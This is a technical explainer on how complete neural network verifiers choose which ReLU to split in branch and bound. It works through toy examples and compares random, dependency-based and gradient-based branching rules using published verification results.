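# Choosing which ReLU to split in complete neural network verification: random, gradient-based and dependency-based rules compared

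## How a complete verifier reaches an answer by splitting ReLUs

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in a given region. Testing can't do this because it runs the network on only a sample of inputs, and a region usually contains infinitely many. A program called a verifier returns either a proof that the network meets a stated condition throughout the region or a counterexample, which is an input in the region that violates the condition.

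The best-studied networks are those whose only nonlinear part is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Once every ReLU is fixed in one of these two states, passing its input on or outputting zero, the whole network is a linear function and easy to analyse. Complete verifiers, which always reach an answer given enough time, therefore take a ReLU whose state is undecided, split the problem into one case for each state, and then move on to another ReLU. A branching rule picks which ReLU to split. The rule does not change the final answer, but it strongly affects how many cases the verifier must check, and therefore whether it finishes before the time limit. Some rules pick at random, and some use gradients. Others estimate how much a split would help, or look for neurons whose state determines the state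 of other neurons.

### The verification question

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) defines the verification problem as checking whether every input in a set X gives an output in a set Y. In the simplest and most common case, X is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, and linear inequalities describe Y.

The standard example is the robustness of an image classifier. Suppose a network correctly labels a picture of a handwritten 7, and every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, can then change by up to 0.1. The possible pictures form a box, and the network is robust if the score for 7 stays above the scores of the other nine digits for every picture in it. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) checked a classifier trained on MNIST, a public collection of handwritten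 digits. They found a misclassified picture inside the box for 4.38% of the samples and proved robustness for all the others.

The other classic example is ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked its networks, which are still a standard benchmark. Each network scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. One property is that the score for "clear of conflict" should never exceed 1500 when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the drone flies at 1,145 feet per second or faster.

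Both questions depend on the sign of one number. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) appends a final layer to the network so that it outputs a single value f, which is positive when the condition holds. For the aircraft, f is 1500 minus the score, and zero also counts as acceptable. For the picture, f is the score of 7 minus the score of a rival digit, and the verifier either repeats the check for all nine rivals or uses a network that outputs the smallest of the nine differences. The property holds if the minimum of f over the region is positive. A verifier seldom has to find that minimum exactly, because any lower bound above zero proves the property and any input with a negative f refutes it.

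### Stable neurons, unstable neurons and the triangle

A neuron computes z, a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer plus a constant, and outputs h = max(0, z). It is active when it outputs z and inactive when it outputs zero. To find out which of these states can occur, the verifier computes pre-activation bounds, a lower bound l and an upper bound u on z over the input region. The method that requires the least computation is interval arithmetic. For the upper bound, it multiplies each positive weight by the largest value its input can take and each negative weight by the smallest, then adds up the results and the constant. For the lower bound, it swaps the largest and smallest values.

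If l is at least zero, the neuron is active for every input in the region. If u is at most zero, it is inactive for every input. In both cases the neuron is stable, and the verifier can replace it with an exact linear function. The neuron is unstable only when l is negative and u is positive. Tjeng and colleagues say their verifier could handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs partly because a large share of the neurons were stable.

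For the unstable ones a verifier uses a relaxation, a set of linear limits that enclose the ReLU. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, uses three:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The last limit is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together the three limits form a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. Linear programming, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints, can use the triangle directly but is slow on large networks. Faster methods, such as those *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds on, keep the upper line and replace the two lower limits with a single line h ≥ αz, where the slope α can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Every such slope gives a valid bound, so the verifier can search for the one that gives the best bound.

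If l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2. It agrees with the ReLU at both ends, but at z = 0, where the true output is 0, it allows outputs up to 1/2. This is the widest gap between the upper line and the ReLU, and for general bounds it equals −ul/(u − l). A lower line with slope 0 is exact for negative z but allows an output of 0 at z = 1, where the ReLU gives 1. If the slope is 1 instead, the line is exact for positive z but allows −1 at z = −1, where the ReLU gives 0. The triangle has an area of 1/2, while the region between the upper line and a single lower line has an area of 1, whatever the lower line's slope. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls the area between the lines and the true function the relaxation error. This error shrinks as l and u move closer to zero, and it vanishes when the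 neuron's state is fixed.

Sometimes the relaxation is enough to prove the property without splitting any ReLU. The running example of Bunel and colleagues has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, between −2 and 2, and two ReLUs that receive x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂. The output y is minus the sum of the two ReLU outputs, and the property is y > −5. Interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU output between 0 and 4, which gives only y ≥ −8 because the calculation allows both outputs to be 4 at once. The triangle relaxation bounds the outputs above by (x₁ + x₂ + 4)/2 and (−x₁ − x₂ + 4)/2. These bounds add up to 4, so y ≥ −4 and the property holds.

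### Branch and bound

A slightly different network defeats the triangle. Let a single input x run from −1 to 1, and let

f(x) = 0.25 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x).

The function f equals 0.25 for negative x, where both ReLUs output zero, and 0.25 + x for positive x. The property f > 0 therefore holds with a margin of 0.25, but the relaxation cannot prove it. At x = 0 the relaxation allows ReLU(x) to be as large as 1/2 while ReLU(2x) is 0, which gives a lower bound of −0.25. Tuning the slope α of a single lower line for ReLU(2x) cannot raise the bound above −0.25. The bound is then −0.25 − |2α − 0.5|, which is −1.75 for α = 1 and reaches its maximum of −0.25 at α = 1/4.

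At this point, the verifier switches to branch and bound, which keeps a list of subproblems. Each subproblem is the original question restricted by the splits that led to it, and the list starts with only the unrestricted question. Branch and bound then repeats five steps.

1. **Bound.** Take a subproblem from the list and compute a lower bound on f with the relaxation.
2. **Discard.** If the bound is above zero, no counterexample can lie in this subproblem. Drop it and take another.
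3. **Look for a counterexample.** Otherwise run the real network on a promising input, for instance the one where the relaxed minimum lies. If f is negative there, stop: the property is false.
4. **Choose.** If neither test settles the matter, let the branching rule select an unstable neuron.
5. **Split.** Replace the subproblem by two, one with the added constraint z ≥ 0 (neuron active) and one with z ≤ 0 (neuron inactive), and go back to the first step.

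In step 3 of the example, the verifier evaluates f at x = 0 and gets 0.25, which does not settle the property. Suppose the rule then selects the neuron that receives x. Fixing this neuron active restricts x to between 0 and 1, so 2x lies between 0 and 2 and the other neuron is also stable. The function is then f = 0.25 + x, with a minimum of 0.25. Fixing it inactive restricts x to between −1 and 0, where both ReLUs output zero and f is 0.25 throughout. The verifier discards both subproblems, which empties the list and proves the property after one split.

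Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) write in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* that most modern verifiers use this scheme, and they describe it as a search tree. The root is the original question, each branching point is a split, and the path to a node lists the states fixed along the way. The search ends when the verifier finds a counterexample at a node or has closed every branch.

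The search strategy determines which subproblem the verifier works on next, and the branching rule determines which neuron it splits there. A good search strategy can lead to an early counterexample if the property is false. But proving a true property requires closing every branch, so if bounds and splits depend only on the current subproblem, the order of visits doesn't affect the size of the tree, and only better bounds or splits can reduce it.

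After a split, the verifier can also shrink the remaining neurons' triangles by recomputing their l and u, as the example did for 2x. Bunel and colleagues point out that updating all the bounds after each split takes a lot of computation, and that on some problems updating only some of the layers is enough.

### Yes/no variables and the number of patterns

The same search can run inside a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, consists of linear constraints in which some variables may take only whole values. Tjeng and colleagues give each unstable neuron one variable a, equal to 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive, and four inequalities:

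h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·a,  h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

With a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h = z, and with a = 0, the first and third force h = 0, so the encoding is exact. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the last two inequalities combine into h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper side of the triangle. The solver starts with this relaxed version and branches on the yes/no variables, so fixing a variable amounts to splitting a neuron.

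Stable neurons need no variable, so good pre-activation bounds reduce the number of variables and also tighten the relaxation for the neurons that remain unstable. Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on an MNIST classifier. With bounds computed for the small box around each picture, the solver explored an average of 1.91 nodes of its search tree and took 0.08 seconds. With bounds computed for all valid pictures, it explored about 650 nodes and took 56 seconds on average. These results are consistent with an earlier trial by Katz and colleagues, whose encoding used one very large constant in place of l and u. The commercial solver Gurobi answered three of eight simple collision-avoidance queries in about a second each and reached the four-hour limit on the other five. According to its logs, those five were the queries on which it could not avoid splitting.

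Splitting ReLUs can produce too many cases to check. An activation pattern assigns a state, active or inactive, to every ReLU. As *Learning to Split* (2025) explains, fixing the pattern turns the network into one affine map (a linear function plus a constant), which is easy to check, but N ReLUs allow up to 2^N patterns. Stable neurons have only one possible state, so the limit is 2^n, where n is the number of unstable neurons. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so if all of them were unstable, there could be about 2 × 10^90 patterns.

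Real searches examine far fewer subproblems than the worst case, because discarding one subproblem rules out every activation pattern beneath it and because many patterns match no input. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs made all the rest stable. They needed about 1.5 million splits in total to prove the "clear of conflict" property for 41 of the 45 networks; the other four timed out.

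No branching rule is likely to make verification fast in every case, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but an algorithm that always finds one in polynomial time would do the same for every problem in NP, and nobody knows such an algorithm. Katz and colleagues stated the result for ReLU networks. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them. The original argument checked the counterexample itself, without showing that it can always be written in reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange check the activation pattern instead, since linear programming can quickly determine whether a given pattern contains a counterexample. They also show that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, but can be solved in polynomial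 time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. The difficulty therefore comes from the undecided neurons that a branching rule chooses among, rather than from the network's depth.

### Splitting the input region instead

A verifier can also split the input region. *Closing the Loop* (2026) distinguishes input splits, which typically halve the region along one input dimension, from neuron splits, which fix the sign of the value entering a ReLU. Bunel and colleagues describe two practical advantages of input splits. Both halves are boxes, so no subproblem can be empty. A smaller box also tightens the bounds in every layer, whereas a neuron split may do little to tighten them in the layers before the chosen neuron.

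Input splitting scales poorly with the number of dimensions. A collision-avoidance network has five inputs, so halving each range a few times makes the box small. An MNIST image has 784, and cutting one pixel's range leaves the other 783 as wide as before. Scoring every dimension before each cut also takes more computation as the number of dimensions grows. Each neuron split permanently removes one unstable neuron, but an input split may not remove any, because some box will always straddle the boundary where a neuron changes state, however small the boxes become. Input splitting still succeeds because the relaxation error inside each box shrinks.

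Current tools choose their method according to the problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the developers' own descriptions of their tools. PyRAT, which came third, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at the same time. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bound computation on graphics processors with branch and bound, and uses a MILP solver for smaller networks.

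### Why the order of splits does not change the answer

A verifier is sound if it never calls an unsafe network safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a correct answer instead of reporting "unknown". A relaxation without splitting is sound because it never overestimates the minimum of f. It is incomplete because its bound can be too low to prove safety, as with the bound of −0.25 for a function that never falls below 0.25. The competition's scoring reflects how much worse users consider a wrong answer than no answer. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. To be fully accepted as correct, a counterexample must lie exactly inside the input region, and the organisers recompute the network's output.

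Splitting makes the method complete under almost any branching rule. Each split permanently fixes one unstable neuron, so no path in the search tree can contain more than n splits. The two halves of a split together cover everything the parent covered, so no counterexample is missed. Once every neuron on a path is fixed, f is affine and all the constraints are linear: the limits on the inputs, plus one inequality for the sign of each z. A linear program then finds the exact minimum or shows that no input fits the pattern. Katz and colleagues use essentially this argument to prove that their method, Reluplex, is complete, splitting every ReLU and then solving each remaining case as a linear problem.

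The only thing this argument requires of the branching rule is that it eventually select for splitting every neuron that is still unstable. A rule that picks at random satisfies this, and so does one that always picks the worst candidate. The rules differ in how much of the tree the verifier has to build.

The other requirement is an exact decision once every neuron is fixed, and a fast bounding method can easily fail to meet it. In the example f(x) = 0.25 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x), one pattern makes the neuron receiving x active and the neuron receiving 2x inactive. The only input that fits is x = 0, where f is 0.25. A method that substitutes the fixed states but omits the inequalities x ≥ 0 and 2x ≤ 0 will minimise 0.25 − x over the whole interval from −1 to 1 and return −0.75. It cannot discard the case with that bound, and no neuron is left to split. Wang and colleagues found that earlier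 bound-propagation methods had this defect, so they could not detect many of the empty subproblems and were incomplete unless they ran time-consuming extra checks. Their own method adds an adjustable multiplier for each split so that the bound takes the inequalities into account. Tjeng and colleagues note that under a time limit even a complete verifier resolves only some of its queries, though a longer limit lets it resolve more.

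## What makes a split good, and random choice as the baseline

According to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), an ideal branching rule would minimise the total time spent computing bounds, and the number of subproblems is often a good approximation of that time. This number cannot be known without building the tree, so practical rules rank neurons by a quantity that can be measured at the current subproblem.

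### Tightening the bound or fixing other neurons

A good split should tighten the bound on the output, so that the verifier can close the branch sooner. It should also leave fewer unstable neurons, since each neuron that becomes stable halves the maximum number of activation patterns below the split.

In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measure the two aims separately. In Marabou, a verifier that builds on Reluplex, they score a split by the number of neurons it fixes, and in α,β-CROWN by the reduction in the bounds. The two scores often agree, because fixing a neuron also removes its relaxation error. They disagree when a neuron's relaxation error has no effect on the output bound, or when a split improves the bound without fixing anything else.

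A two-neuron example from *Learning to Split* shows that two splits can fix equally many neurons but affect the output bound differently. The inputs satisfy −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, the neurons receive 2x₁ and x₁ − x₂, and the output is −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The question is whether the output can fall to −0.5. If the first neuron is inactive, then x₁ ≤ 0, so the second is inactive too. If the second neuron is active, then x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0, so the first is active too, although the paper mistakenly says that splitting the second neuron never fixes the first. Either split therefore fixes the other neuron in one of its two children. With the first neuron inactive, the output is always 0, so that child needs no further splitting, whereas with the second neuron active, the output can be as low as −2.

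### A four-neuron network in which the order matters

A slightly larger network, constructed for the purpose, makes it possible to count the leaves for every order. A leaf is a subproblem that the verifier closes without splitting it further. Three inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ each run from −1 to 1, and

a = x₁ + x₂ + 0.6,  b = x₁ − 0.5,  c = x₂ − 0.5,  d = x₃,

y = ReLU(b) + ReLU(c) − ReLU(a) + 3 ReLU(d).

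The property is y < 3.2, so f is 3.2 − y. The value entering a lies between −1.4 and 2.6, the values entering b and c lie between −1.5 and 0.5, and the value entering d lies between −1 and 1. All four neurons are therefore unstable.

The true maximum of y is 3, because the last term is at most 3 and the other three terms never add up to more than zero. If b and c are both inactive, only −ReLU(a) remains, which is at most zero. If b is active and c is not, x₁ is at least 0.5, which makes a active, and the three terms add up to −1.1 − x₂, which is at most −0.1. The same holds with b and c exchanged. If both are active, the sum is −1.6.

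The triangle relaxation gives a weaker bound. Its upper lines for b and c are (x₁ + 1)/4 and (x₂ + 1)/4. ReLU(a) is subtracted in y, so the relaxation uses its lower bounds, 0 and a, whose maximum is exactly ReLU(a). The upper line for d is also exact at x₃ = 1, where the maximum occurs. All the error therefore comes from b and c. With s = x₁ + x₂, the bound is 3 plus the maximum of (s + 2)/4 − max(0, s + 0.6), which is 0.35 at s = −0.6. The bound is therefore 3.35, and the proof fails by 0.15.

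The table shows what each possible first split achieves if the verifier then recomputes all pre-activation bounds and uses the new inequality.

| First split | Bound on y, neuron active | Bound on y, neuron inactive | Other states forced | Fewest leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3.35 | 3.00 | b and c inactive, if a is inactive | 4 |
| b | 2.90 | 3.35 | a active, if b is active | 3 |
| c | 2.90 | 3.35 | a active, if c is active | 3 |
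| d | 3.35 | 0.35 | none | 4 |

Splitting b first gives a proof with three leaves. If b is active, the bound falls to 2.90 and the child closes. If b is inactive, the bound stays at 3.35, because the relaxation still allows x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 0.4, which puts a at zero and lets the line for c reach 0.35. Splitting c in this child then finishes the proof, with a bound of 2.90 when c is active and 3.00 when c is inactive.

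Splitting a first settles b and c in only one of the two children. When a is inactive, x₁ + x₂ is at most −0.6. Since neither input can be below −1, neither can exceed 0.4, so b and c are both inactive. When a is active, the bound stays at 3.35 and the verifier must still split b and c. Splitting d first closes the inactive child by a wide margin but leaves the same work in the active one, so both choices need at least four leaves.

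In any order, each split closes one child, and the other stays at 3.35 until the verifier has split both b and c. A proof with k splits therefore has k + 1 leaves. In a uniformly random order, the later of b and c comes second with probability 1/6, third with probability 1/3 and fourth with probability 1/2. These cases give 3, 4 and 5 leaves, with a mean of 13/3, or about 4.33. The counts assume that the verifier recomputes the bounds after each split. If it kept the old triangles for b and c after fixing a inactive, that child would stay at 3.35 too, and a proof that starts with a would need at least six leaves.

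Neuron d has the largest weight, so a gradient-based score would favour it, and neuron a has the highest dependency degree. Neither is split in the shortest proof. A rule that splits one of them and then b and c needs four leaves, which is still better than the random average. A rule that splits both first needs five, which is worse than the random average. The weights were chosen to produce this result, so the example shows only that no such ranking is right for all networks, not how often trained networks behave this way.

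### Why balance between the two children matters

The simplest argument for balanced splits is that they finish sooner when the children are solved in parallel. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) compares a split whose children take 10 and 300 seconds with one whose children take 150 and 160. Both total 310 seconds, but with two processors the first split finishes after 300 seconds and the second after 160.

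Balance also affects the size of the tree, even on one processor. Suppose the bound has to rise by 6 before a branch closes. If every split raises it by 1 in both children, the tree has 2⁶ = 64 leaves. If every split raises it by 0.5 in one child and 1.5 in the other, the average gain is the same but the tree has 129 leaves, because branches with small gains need more splits to close. If a split gives zero gain in one child, that branch never closes unless a later split does better.

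Research on integer programming has produced several formulas that reward balance. With g₁ and g₂ as the gains in the two children, *Non-Monotonicity of Branching Rules with respect to Linear Relaxations* (2024) lists three common ones:

- the product, max(g₁, ε) · max(g₂, ε), where ε is a small positive number;
- the weighted sum, (1 − μ) · min(g₁, g₂) + μ · max(g₁, g₂), with μ = 1/6 as a recommended value;
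- the ratio rule, which finds the number φ > 1 that solves φ^max(g₁, g₂) − φ^|g₁ − g₂| − 1 = 0 and prefers the split with the smallest φ.

The number φ is the factor by which the tree grows for each additional unit of bound that must be gained, if all later splits bring the same gains. It is 2 for gains of 1 and 1, and about 2.15 for gains of 0.5 and 1.5. According to *Further Results on an Abstract Model for Branching* (2019), Achterberg found that the product outperformed the weighted sum by more than 10% on integer-programming benchmarks. No formula is best on every problem. In *An Abstract Model for Branching and its Application to Mixed Integer Programming* (2015), the ratio rule needed 5.91 times as many nodes as the product on one problem and 0.42 times as many on another.

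A score based on counts of fixed neurons can favor balanced splits in the same way. Davis and colleagues score a split as pq/(p + q + 1), where p and q are the numbers of neurons it fixes in its two children. A split that fixes 9 and 1 scores 9/11, or about 0.8, while one that fixes 5 and 5 scores 25/11, or about 2.3.

None of these scores leads to the shortest proof in the four-neuron network. Every first split leaves one child at 3.35, so the smaller of the two gains is always zero. The count-based score is also zero for all four neurons, even for a, where splitting fixes two neurons in one child and none in the other. The product and the weighted sum then rank the neurons by the larger gain. They put d first because its inactive child improves by 3.00, compared with 0.45 for b and c and 0.35 for a.

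Most of that gain of 3.00 is worthless, because the child needed an improvement of only 0.15 to close. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, avoid this distortion with a measure that ignores any gain beyond zero:

m = (min(f₁, 0) + min(f₂, 0) − 2f₀)/(−2f₀),

where f₀ is the parent's lower bound on f and f₁ and f₂ are those of the children. Here f₀ is −0.15, one child always closes and the other stays at −0.15, so all four neurons score exactly 0.5. A tie is better than a preference for d, but it still does not pick out b and c. Their advantage appears only when a rule considers two splits together.

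A rule can estimate balance with less computation by examining the pre-activation bounds instead of the children. Wu and colleagues define the polarity of a neuron as (l + u)/(u − l), which is zero when the interval is symmetric around zero and close to 1 or −1 when it lies almost entirely on one side. A strongly lopsided neuron probably has one easy child and one hard one, so their rule prefers polarities near zero. It considers only the first few per cent of the unstable neurons, starting from the input side. If it is applied to all four neurons of the example, where the polarity is 0 for d, 0.3 for a and −0.5 for b and c, it splits d, then a, then b and c, and uses five leaves, the most that any order can take. Symmetric bounds suggest that the two children will be equally constrained, but they do not indicate whether the neuron matters to the property.

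### Why a poor choice near the top costs more

In the example, a wasted split adds only one leaf because one of its children closes at once, but often neither child does. Wu and colleagues observed that for many possible splits, one or both subproblems took about as long to solve as the original, or longer. The verifier must then do much the same proof twice. If a subproblem needs T leaves and the verifier first splits k neurons that have no effect on the proof, the proof grows to 2^k · T leaves.

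A small change to the network shows this. Reduce the weight on d from 3 to 0.1 and the target from 3.2 to 0.3. The true maximum is now 0.1, so the margin is still 0.2, and the root bound of 0.45 still exceeds the target by 0.15. But fixing d inactive now lowers the bound only to 0.35, which is still above the target. Splitting b and then c still takes three leaves, since d never needs a split. If the verifier splits d between b and c, it must split c twice, and the tree has five leaves. If it splits d first, both children need the full three-leaf proof, and the tree has six. Splitting d and then a before the other two takes eight. Random selection averages 67/12 leaves, or about 5.6, which is 2.6 more than the best order, up from 1.3 more in the original network.

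Lu and Kumar report the same pattern in real searches. A few poor decisions at the beginning or in the middle could raise the number of splits substantially, while decisions near the end mattered little. They also point out that errors tend to repeat, because the two children usually resemble their parent and a rule that chooses poorly for the parent is likely to choose poorly for both children. Their method therefore switches to a different rule whenever m falls below 0.2. Random selection is less exposed to this problem because each draw is independent of earlier mistakes.

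The most direct evidence that early splits matter comes from an experiment by Davis and colleagues with α,β-CROWN. For only the first few rounds of the search, they replaced the tool's usual rule with a slower one that simulates two levels of splits. On one image classifier, using the slower rule for just the first round cut the average time from 19.10 seconds to 16.15 on the 32 properties that needed branching and were proved. Using it for five rounds cut the time to 15.08 seconds, and ten rounds cut it to 14.99, so nearly three quarters of the reduction came from the first round. On another classifier, ten rounds were slower than five because the extra computation took more time than it saved.

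*Learning to Split* compares rules only after the first three levels of splits, which one existing rule selects for all of them. This isolates the rules' performance deeper in the tree but leaves out the decisions with the greatest effect, so the measured differences may be smaller than in a full search.

### Random selection as a control

In random selection, the verifier recomputes the pre-activation bounds at each subproblem and picks one of the neurons that are still unstable. Each has an equal chance of being picked, independent of earlier picks. The experimenter repeats the whole run with several seeds for the random number generator and reports the spread as well as the average.

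Repeating the random runs is essential because a single run can be lucky. In the four-neuron network, a random run has a one-in-six chance of finding the three-leaf proof, and would then appear to beat a rule that splits neuron a first and needs four leaves. Networks of practical size have many more candidates; in Lu and Kumar's experiments, a subproblem typically had about 1,300 unstable neurons.

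Comparing a rule with random selection while keeping everything else the same, including the bounds, search strategy, hardware and time limit, measures what the rule's ranking contributes. Without this control, a fast result might come from good bounds or from splitting itself. Random selection takes almost no time to compute, so an informed rule can produce fewer subproblems and still take longer overall. A comparison should therefore report both the number of subproblems, which reflects the quality of the choices, and the total time, which includes the time spent making them.

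Several procedures resemble random selection but differ from it. Taking neurons in the order a program stores them is arbitrary but not random, and usually favours the early layers. Drawing at random within one layer keeps any advantage gained by choosing that layer. Leaving the choice to a general-purpose solver means using the solver's own selection rules.

Lu and Kumar list two early verifiers, Reluplex and Ehlers's method, as examples of random selection, but other accounts differ. Bunel and colleagues write that Reluplex leaves the splitting order to the component that manages its case splits, while *When to Trust AI* (2023) says that the choice depends on how often a ReLU's constraint is violated. Wu and colleagues support the second account. They write that Reluplex first tries to repair a ReLU whose input and output do not match, and splits it only after a set number of repairs, originally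 20. Ehlers's method delegates branching to a solver for Boolean logic. Results from these tools therefore cannot serve as a random baseline. Lu and Kumar also call random selection inefficient and say that it often ends in exhaustive search, but their experiments do not include it.

### Random against dependency-based branching in Venus2

*Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2021) directly compares random branching with a dependency-based rule. Its tool, Venus2, splits the neuron with the highest dependency degree for a few levels and then passes the subproblems to a MILP solver. In one experiment, Kouvaros and Lomuscio replaced only the dependency rule with random branching. They used three MNIST classifiers with 2, 4 and 6 layers of 256 ReLUs, 25 correctly classified images for each, a perturbation radius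 of 0.05 and a limit of 30 minutes per image.

| Network | Dependency rule: verified, mean time | Random: verified, mean time | Extra time with random, recomputed | Percentage in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 25 of 25, 2.8 s | 25 of 25, 4.27 s | 52.5% | 52.49% |
| 4 layers | 25 of 25, 383 s | 23 of 25, 712 s | 85.9% | 48% |
| 6 layers | 25 of 25, 606 s | 18 of 25, 1,105 s | 82.5% | 82.49% |

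The paper describes the dependency rule as 82.49% faster on the 6-layer network, meaning that random branching took 82.49% longer. The dependency rule therefore reduced the running time by 45%. The 48% figure for the 4-layer network does not match the reported times, because it would require the dependency rule to have taken about 480 seconds instead of 383. The percentage for single-threaded execution on the same network also implies about 480 seconds, but the percentage for a third ablation matches 383. The two percentages that imply 480 seconds probably come from a different run.

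The times also understate the difference. In the paper's main results, tools that solved nothing on a benchmark have a mean time of exactly 1,800 seconds, which suggests that each timeout counts as the full 30 minutes. Random branching failed to verify seven images on the 6-layer network, and these would have taken longer than 30 minutes by an unknown amount. If each of them was counted as 30 minutes, the 18 images it did verify took about 835 seconds each on average.

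The comparison uses only 25 images. On the 6-layer network, the dependency rule verified every image, so the seven images on which the two rules disagreed all favour it. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a result this one-sided would occur about once in 64 trials. The two disagreements on the 4-layer network could easily be chance. Kouvaros and Lomuscio mention no repeated seeds, so the results do not show how much random branching varies from run to run. Kouvaros and Lomuscio also do not say whether the random version still used dependencies to fix further neurons after each choice. If it did not, part of the gap comes from that step and not from the choice of neuron.

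By default, Venus2 makes several splits from one analysis of the dependencies, even though the later choices may no longer have the highest degree. In another ablation in the same paper, Kouvaros and Lomuscio made it repeat the analysis before every split. This version verified 17 images on the 6-layer network in a mean time of 1,097 seconds, practically the same as random branching. On the 2-layer network it took 6.63 seconds, compared with 4.27 for random branching. It stayed clearly ahead only on the 4-layer network, where it verified 24 images in a mean time of 472 seconds. The advantage over random branching depended on limiting the time spent on analysis as well as on the ranking itself.

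### Other comparisons with a random baseline

*PEREGRiNN* (Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) provides a second random baseline. Its verifier solves a relaxed problem and finds the neurons whose relaxed output differs from what the ReLU would produce. It computes the slack of each one, which is the amount by which the relaxed output exceeds the value entering the neuron, and splits the neuron with the largest slack in the earliest undecided layer. The paper compares this rule with a random choice among the undecided neurons and with a deliberately bad rule that picks the smallest slack.

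The test covered 200 robustness problems on MNIST classifiers with 512 to 1,536 ReLUs. Choosing the largest slack proved more properties within a given time than either alternative, and far fewer problems needed 250 to 350 solver calls. The results appear only as plots, so the size of the advantage over random choice is hard to state. All three versions work through the network layer by layer, so the comparison tests the value of ranking neurons within a layer, not whether starting near the input helps.

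In integer programming, *A Theoretical and Computational Analysis of Full Strong-Branching* (2021) uses a more demanding design. It compares random selection and several informed rules with the smallest possible tree, which it computes by dynamic programming, building the best solution from the best solutions of smaller problems. This shows where each rule falls between random choice and the optimum. The same calculation can be done by hand for the four-neuron network, where the optimum is 3 leaves and the random average is 4.33, but a verifier with more than a thousand candidates at each step cannot compute the optimum this way.

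Recent verification studies, including *Learning to Split*, Davis and colleagues, and *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, compare informed rules with one another but not with random selection. In the last of these, the proposed rule needed 8 branches on average on one image classifier, but a version that ranked neurons using the network's own gradient needed more than 300,000. An informed score can evidently perform very badly, but without a random baseline we can't tell whether this one did worse than using no information.

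## Gradient-based scores

Many branching rules use derivatives to rank neurons by how strongly the output responds to each one. A backward pass computes these derivatives for every neuron at once. The verification literature uses the word "gradient" loosely for three quantities: the network's own gradient at one input, a range that contains the gradient at every input in the region, and the bound coefficient, which is the weight a neuron receives in the linear bound on the output.

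### One backward pass with three kinds of slope

Let z_j be the value entering neuron j and h_j its output. The function f is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant, so the pass begins with those weights. It then works back towards the input and repeats two steps for each layer:

G(z_j) = s_j · G(h_j),  G(h_i) = Σ_j W_ji · G(z_j).

Here G is the number that the pass assigns to a value, s_j is the slope for neuron j, and W_ji is the weight from neuron i in the previous layer to neuron j. The slope is 1 if the neuron is active throughout the region and 0 if it is inactive throughout. The three quantities differ only in the slope they use for unstable neurons.

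The network's own gradient uses the true slope at a chosen input x, which is 1 if z_j is positive there and 0 if it is negative. (At exactly zero the ReLU has no derivative, and programs usually take 0.) Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices*, write the result for the network's inputs as a product of matrices. For a network with L layers of weights it is

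J = W_L Σ_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ Σ_1 W_1,

where each Σ is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that records which neurons are active at x. Stopping the product earlier gives the gradient for a hidden layer. The answer is exact, but it holds only for inputs with the same activation pattern as x.

To cover a whole region, the pass can use the range [0, 1] as the slope of every unstable neuron and carry out the multiplications and additions in interval arithmetic. Each step then becomes

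[g_lo, g_hi] at h_j → [min(0, g_lo), max(0, g_hi)] at z_j.

The resulting range contains the gradient at every input in the region, though it may be much wider than necessary.

The bound coefficient comes from the relaxation. Suppose the pass has reached neuron j with coefficient A_j on its output h_j. A lower bound on f needs an upper limit on h_j if A_j is negative and a lower limit if A_j is positive. The pass therefore replaces h_j by the upper line, with slope u/(u − l), or by the lower line αz_j:

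G(z_j) = A_j · u/(u − l) if A_j < 0,  G(z_j) = A_j · α if A_j ≥ 0.

It also adds up the constants from the upper lines. When it reaches the input, it has a linear function that lies below f throughout the region, along with the coefficients A_j it computed on the way.

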